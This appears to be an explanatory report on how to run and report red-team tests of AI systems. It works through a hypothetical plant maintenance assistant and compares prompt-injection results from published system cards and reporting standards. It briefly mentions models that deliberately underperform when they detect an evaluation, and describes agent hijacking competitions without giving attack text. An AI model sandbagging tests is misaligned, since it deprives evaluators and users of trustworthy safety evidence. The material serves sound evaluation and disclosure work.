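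Drawing test cases at random from real use would narrow the gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests this approach on 4,961 recorded coding sessions. After each randomly chosen session, the method calculates an upper bound on the chance that another session will contain a type of failure not yet seen. The plant could apply a similar method to its work orders, but these wouldn't include attacks that nobody has tried there.

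Even a representative sample can mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. Some models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one policy for everything it takes to be a test, testers learn more about that policy from further trials, but not about the model's behaviour in use. The plant's assistant might behave differently for a more ordinary reason, such as a faster network in the simulation. The team can compare logs from real jobs with those from the 200 trials to see whether the assistant rereads the plan as reliably in use.

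These problems help explain a common view, described in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), that tests can show the least a system can do but never the most. A clean result puts an upper limit on how often one procedure succeeds under the test conditions, but it doesn't limit what a different attack might achieve.

### What one reproduced failure establishes

Suppose that after the 200 clean trials, a member of the red team explores the repaired system freely. She finds that if the assistant's login to the shared plan has expired, the assistant can't reread the plan and directs the technician to valve A. She restores the system from the saved copy, repeats the steps and gets the same result.

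The team should first confirm that the failure is real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated tool that reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. When real successes are rare, such false alarms can easily outnumber them. At the plant, someone has to listen to the recording and check the logs to confirm that the plan named valve B when the assistant named valve A.

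Once confirmed, the failure proves that this version of the assistant can give a wrong direction when its login has expired and an update is late. It also disproves any claim that the repair always works. The 200 trials without a failure don't weaken this evidence, because none included an expired login. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that one verified failure with serious consequences can justify a fix even if nobody knows how common the failure is. Here the developers could make the assistant refuse to name a valve whenever it can't read the plan.

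The failure doesn't show how often technicians would get a wrong direction. As Palia and colleagues put it, "discovery is not prevalence". If one of the 200 planned trials had failed, the team could have counted it, and the upper bound for independent trials would have risen from 1.5% to 2.3%. The team can't count this failure that way, because the tester went looking for it. To estimate the frequency, the team would need to know how often logins expire during maintenance, how often an update is late at the same time, and how often the assistant then answers from memory.

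## Reporting the results: existing standards and a model report

The plant's team has three results to report: the original valve test, the clean test after the repair, and the wrong direction that a tester got when the assistant's login had expired. The managers will use the report to decide whether the repair is good enough, and the assistant's supplier will use it to work out what to fix. Neither saw the trials, so the report needs enough detail for them to judge the results themselves.

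### Law and formal standards

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them with attacks and document the tests. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies covered by Article 55. The plant uses another company's model, so Article 55 doesn't cover it.

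A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the model's systemic risks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the code also requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the valve test, internal validity means that the delay caused the extra errors, and the control trials and random order support this. External validity means that the result also applies to real maintenance, which a simulation can't fully establish. Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the test and get a similar result.

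Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Organisations usually follow them by choice, though a law or contract can make them compulsory. The series most relevant to red teams is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, numbered 42119, and much of it is unfinished:

- Part 2 is an overview of testing AI systems, which ISO/IEC released on 3 November 2025. It is meant to help testers produce standardised records that auditors and regulators can use.
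- Part 3 is about verification and validation, and was on sale as a draft in 2026. ISO/IEC includes the interaction between AI and non-AI components, which at the plant would cover the message service.
- Part 7 is about red teaming. ISO/IEC began the project in April 2025, and Germany's standards body still listed it as a project in August 2026. ISO/IEC describes the planned guidance as "technology-agnostic", so it could apply to agents and headsets.
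- Part 8 is about generative AI that takes text and returns text. ISO/IEC has a working draft, whose scope includes interpreting and documenting results. An assistant that also reads camera images seems to fall outside it.

The European standards body ETSI has an AI security standard, EN 304 223. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* explains that the standard requires security testing before release and again before an operator deploys the system, and encourages using independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in promoting the standard.

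### Drafts and voluntary guidance

NIST's 2024 generative AI profile is voluntary guidance on managing risk. NIST gives more detailed advice on reporting in AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance that it opened for comment until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers language models and agents, but only in automated benchmark tests. It recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising too far, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) discusses how the draft treats the software around an agent's model, the agent's budget and the conditions for stopping it. The comment also points out that many people who rely on results, such as insurers, aren't technical. The plant's managers also rely on results and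 aren't technical.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It doesn't cover red teaming, but many of its requirements are just as useful there. The table compares it with *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's industry department (ISED) that applies to evaluations in general.

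| Subject | STREAM | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact model versions and active safeguards | The version, settings and prompts |
| Effort | The techniques for getting the model to perform at its best, and the number of runs | Whether the test represents a single attempt or many |
| Scoring | How the developer created the criteria, how well human graders agreed, and whether anyone checked an automatic grader | The instructions to human graders, or the judge model's version and prompt, and the extent of human checks |
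| Uncertainty | A measure of uncertainty | Confidence intervals in almost every evaluation |
| Limits | What would disprove the conclusions, and whether the developer registered this in advance | Where the results may not apply, and any conflicts of interest |

STREAM also calls for a comparison with human performance or, where that makes no sense, with another baseline. For an attack, the most useful comparison is with the control condition.

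ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It warns that another model's score of 87 may not be better, because the intervals overlap. This is right for those scores, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If the other model had scored 93, its interval would be 86% to 97%, which overlaps with the first, but the interval for the difference would be about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero. A report that compares two conditions should therefore give the interval for the difference.

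STREAM covers the quality of a report, not of the test behind it, so a badly designed test can meet every requirement, though the report should then make its faults easier to find. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers often omit basic details or change a published test without fully explaining how. For its o3 report, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in an existing biology test with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader needs to know exactly what changed before comparing the scores with earlier ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later used STREAM to examine three developers' reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so the developers couldn't have followed it.

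Of these documents, the Cloud Security Alliance's voluntary red-teaming guide deals most directly with multi-agent systems because it covers dependencies between agents. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an online summary, lists the guide's suggested measures, including the share of attacks that succeed, the time to contain a weakness, and the number of undetected malicious actions. OWASP's advice to report every untested threat category is a useful addition. The International Network excludes red teaming and agents from its document, but says many of its practices also apply to agents.

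NIST is also drafting a general framework for testing AI and opened it for comment until 6 October (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026). It covers agents and models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and evaluators can adapt it to their own systems. The stated subjects of these documents are language models, agents or AI systems in general, not mixed reality. A team that tests headsets can still use them, but should also report the headset model, what each person saw, and where the virtual objects appeared.

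### Two system cards compared

AI developers publish safety test results in the "system cards" that accompany new models. In 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reported how often attackers could hijack each model through content it read while acting as an agent.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main result, that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result includes the number of attempts, which affects the comparison. Attackers' success rate against Sol was ten times their rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, but about 15 times with one attempt (3.1% versus 0.2%).

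The type of attacker is also clear, because Anthropic used a fixed list of 1,130 attacks already known to work on several models. The number of trials is less clear, because it also depends on how many times each attack ran. The other models provide a comparison but not a control, which would measure how often the action happens without an attack. For an action such as sending data to a stranger, that rate should be close to zero.

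A reader can't calculate an interval from these figures alone, because the attacks share just 28 scenarios. The 2.0% is probably an average of the estimated chance of success in each scenario. It can't be the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, since even one scenario out of 28 would be 3.6%.

A simple example shows how few successes could produce such a figure. Suppose each scenario had 40 attacks, each attack ran once, and only two succeeded, both in the same scenario. The success rate for one attempt would be 2 in 1,120, or 0.2%. An attacker who picked 15 of the 40 attacks at random would include at least one of the two with a probability of

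1 − (25/40 × 24/39) ≈ 0.62.

Averaged over 28 scenarios, this is 2.2%, close to the published 2.0%. Anthropic may have run each attack many times and seen many more successes, but readers need those counts to judge how precise the published figure is.

OpenAI's results use a different attacker, an automated one called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. TechRepublic notes that the rates aren't probabilities of a security breach. Its summary gives the attacker type and the route of attack, but readers need the card for the trials, attempts, control and interval, because "low" and "higher" could describe results from 50 trials or 5,000. OpenAI's rates also can't be compared directly with the 20.0%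 Anthropic measured for Sol, because the attacks were different.

### A report of the valve test

The plant's team writes a separate entry for each test. The entry for the original valve test might look like this, with invented details where the example has not yet supplied them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Delaying a plan update by two minutes makes the assistant direct technicians to the old valve more often. |
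| System | Assistant 4.2 and planning agent 2.7, tested from 7 to 11 September 2026. The appendix lists the models, prompts, tools and permissions. |
| Attacker | Already has access to the message service. Can hold back one update per trial, but can't alter it or block the shared plan. Doesn't adapt. |
| Method | The red team wrote 40 scenarios and simulated each one five times with the delay and five times without it, in random order. The technician's question was a recording. |
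| Success criterion | The assistant names valve A after the plan has changed to valve B, even if it adds a warning or corrects itself. |
| With the delay | 36 of 200 trials (18%; 95% interval 10% to 30%). The failures occurred in 10 scenarios. |
| Without the delay | 6 of 200 trials (3%), in six other scenarios. |
| Difference | 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26), allowing for repeated runs of each scenario. |
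| Other outcomes | With the delay, the assistant named valve B in 152 trials, refused in 10 and crashed in 2. Without it, the assistant named B in 191 and refused in 3. |
| Scoring | Two reviewers scored every trial without knowing its condition. A third settled three disagreements. |
| Exclusions | Four attacked trials and three control trials were invalid because the equipment failed. The team repeated all seven. |
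| Registration | The team registered the plan on 1 September and made no later changes. |
| Interests | The plant employs the red team. The supplier provided the simulator and commented on a draft, but couldn't change the results. |
| Limits | The test covers one type of attack and one length of delay. The scenarios aren't a random sample of the plant's work. Trials ended as the update arrived, so they don't show whether the assistant later corrected itself. |
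| Conclusion | In simulated maintenance jobs, a two-minute delay raised the rate at which this version of the assistant named the wrong valve from 3% to 18%. |

The conclusion attributes the increase to the delay because the two conditions differed in nothing else. It doesn't mention accidents, because no technician took part, or the chance of an attack, because the red team didn't measure it. The entry also gives the number of failing scenarios, which helps the supplier because ten scenarios that fail repeatedly suggest a fault that engineers can look for, such as valves with similar names.

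The team also states the managers' five-point threshold beside the result, because the interval goes slightly below it. Readers can then see whether the managers followed their own rule. STREAM similarly asks developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out.

The repaired assistant is a different version, so it needs a separate entry. That entry gives both upper bounds for the 200 clean trials, 1.5% and 7.2%, and the assumption behind each. The entry for the expired-login failure includes the steps, the logs and the successful repetition, but no percentage.

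### A misleading report of the same test

Someone else at the plant might summarise the results as follows:

> AI assistant sends workers to the wrong valve in 80% of cyberattacks. Engineers have now fixed the problem, and the assistant passed all 200 follow-up tests.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "80%" | This is four failures in five runs of one scenario, chosen from 40 because it had one of the worst results. The overall rate was 18%. |
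| "Sends workers to the wrong valve" | The assistant named a valve in response to a recording. When the team later played wrong directions to 30 technicians, only nine closed the wrong valve. |
| "Cyberattacks" | The team tested one attack, by someone who already had access to the message service. |
| No control result | The assistant also named the wrong valve in 3% of trials without an attack, so the delay didn't cause every error. |
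| "Fixed" | The assistant can still give a wrong direction when its login has expired. |
| "Passed all 200 follow-up tests" | The 200 trials covered only 40 scenarios, and none of them included an expired login. |

Choosing the worst scenario for the summary would mislead readers even if the summary gave the full count, "four of five". Suppose every scenario had the same 18% chance of failure in each run. A particular scenario would have a 4.4% chance of failing at least three times in five runs, but the chance that at least one of 40 scenarios did so would be 83% (1 − 0.956<sup>40</sup>). The worst result would usually be 60% or more, even though no scenario was more dangerous than the others. In the actual test, some scenarios clearly were more dangerous, but five runs are too few to measure how dangerous. The 95% interval for four failures in five runs is 38% to 96%, and this doesn't account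 for choosing the scenario after seeing the results.

The team can report its worst scenarios if it explains how it chose them and gives the results for all 40. It can also run those scenarios again, because new runs aren't affected by the original selection.

A supplier could make the opposite mistake by announcing that the assistant "avoided the wrong valve in 89.5% of 400 tests". The figure is correct, since 358 of the 400 trials had no wrong direction. But half the trials had no attack, so adding more control trials would make the assistant look even safer.

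### Selective reporting and failed attacks

A model's reported attack success rate can depend largely on the choice of test. In the general test used in the Opus 5 comparison, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of single attempts. In a coding environment, VentureBeat reported, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. VentureBeat's headline gave 31% for a browser agent before its safeguards took effect. Someone promoting or criticising the model could therefore choose an accurate figure that suits their case. Anthropic published the results for each setting separately, so readers can look for the setting closest to their own.

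McCaslin and colleagues describe other ways selection can mislead. A developer might test a model only with its safeguards switched on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Developers have also tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared a new model with a competitor's outdated score. To guard against this, a report should list every version the team tested and every active safeguard.

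The report should also list the attacks that failed. Suppose a team tries 20 attacks that have no effect and compares each with the control at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one attack will seem to work (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). A report that described only that attack would present a chance result as a real effect. Failed attacks also show the supplier which protections to keep, provided the attacks reached the system.

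In the valve test's pilot, the team might have tried delays of 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes and chosen the longest because it caused the most errors. That choice would have been reasonable, and it wouldn't have biased the 18% because the main test used new scenarios. But readers should know about it, because delays on the plant's real network might be mostly shorter.

### Changes after seeing the results

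A team sometimes has good reasons to change its analysis. The International Network advises evaluators who adjust their method during an evaluation to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It gives the example of evaluators who have to revise their scoring instructions to cover answers they didn't anticipate.

Suppose the supplier objects that "valve A, unless the plan has changed" should not count as a failure. Five of the 36 failures contain this warning. Without them, the rate would fall to 31 in 200, or 15.5%. The team registered its rule before the test, so it keeps 18% as the main result and reports 15.5% beside it, along with the supplier's argument. Readers who agree with the supplier can use the lower figure. If the team had replaced 18% with 15.5%, nobody could tell whether it had a good reason or wanted to please the supplier. Under STREAM, developers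 should also describe any notable disagreement over what their results mean.

Published reports can change too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on 9 September, recording the changes in a dated log. The revision clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training the model. It also expanded on the limitations, cautioning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its GPT-5.6 card after publication as well. Anyone who cites a system card should therefore give the date of the version they used.

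News reports may leave out the caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. This is a good result, but it is far from showing that Anthropic has solved the problem.

### Conflicts of interest and independent review

ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the company whose system they test. Anthropic ranks its own model first in its card, and HackerOne and other security firms benefit when people worry about attacks. These interests give readers more reason to look for an independent check, though they don't make the findings wrong.

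Complete independence is hard because those who know a system best usually have a stake in it. The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. According to NIST, CAISI analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The developers could explain their models' behaviour but had reason to prefer favourable interpretations. Including two government bodies helps, but it would also help readers to know who chose the measures and who could veto a finding.

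*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report such details about the test itself. At the plant, these would include who paid for the test, how long the team had, what it could access, and who reviewed the report. Under STREAM, developers should also report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before releasing the model. This matters because a reviewer who receives 400 recordings the day before the assistant goes into use can't check many of them.

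The EU code goes further and requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or that it couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second may be necessary while few people have the right skills, but a developer that relies on it has had less outside scrutiny and should say so in its report.

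The plant asks an engineer from another company to review the valve test. She compares the report with the registered plan, recalculates the results from the logs, and, because there are only 400 recordings, scores them all herself. Checking a sample would be quicker but much weaker. If she rechecked 30 of the 164 attacked trials that the reviewers had scored as safe and found no mistakes, the reviewers could still plausibly have missed as many as 14 failures. She also asks for a list of every test the team ran that month, because an accurate report of one test wouldn't reveal whether the team left out another.

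### How much of an attack to publish

Other researchers can check a result more easily if they have the exact attack, but so can criminals who want to use it. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public step-by-step instructions for attacking the model. It recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for different audiences:

| Audience | What the plant's team provides |
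|---|---|
| The public | The entry for each test, a general description of the attack, and a few sample scenarios |
| A trusted reviewer | All the scenarios, logs and recordings, and the scoring instructions |
| The supplier | Everything it needs to reproduce and fix the failures |

The team can publish more detail about some attacks than others. The valve test assumed that the attacker already had access to the message service, so there is no break-in method to keep secret. The delay is easy to understand, and describing it helps other plants test their own assistants. The expired-login failure is riskier to publish because anyone with access could copy the steps. Until the supplier fixes it, the public entry contains only a warning that the assistant may give outdated directions when it can't read the plan, and advice to technicians to check the plan themselves.

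The Gray Swan competition used a similar approach. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), each developer received the attacks on its own models, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full dataset, and the public received part of it. Outsiders can therefore study some of the attacks but must rely on others for results that depend on the rest. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, as Anthropic's collection shows, so a developer that receives only the attacks on its own models may remain unaware of another attack that would also work on them. Bodies that hold the full dataset are better placed to notice such an attack and warn the developer.

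A company can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and readers can't easily tell whether a missing detail was dangerous or just embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. At the plant, the outside engineer could confirm that the login failure is real and that the public description is accurate. Readers would still have to trust her, but she has less reason than the supplier to play down the problem.

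Another reason for the team to withhold most of its scenarios is that developers may train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then do well on the test without being any safer. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the test material and using it to check for this. Researchers can also put a unique string of text, called a canary, in the material they publish to make it easier to detect in a model's training data. The plant's team publishes five of its 40 scenarios so readers can see what they are like. If a later version of the assistant does much better on those five than on the other 35, the supplier may have fitted it to the published ones.

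Withholding details also needs a time limit, since a supplier that controls the publication date could postpone it indefinitely. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a fault before they publish the details. The plant and the supplier agree on the same period for the login failure, with an extension only if the outside engineer confirms that the supplier has nearly finished a repair. Other plants that use the assistant get a private warning straight away, because their technicians could receive a wrong direction during those 90 days.
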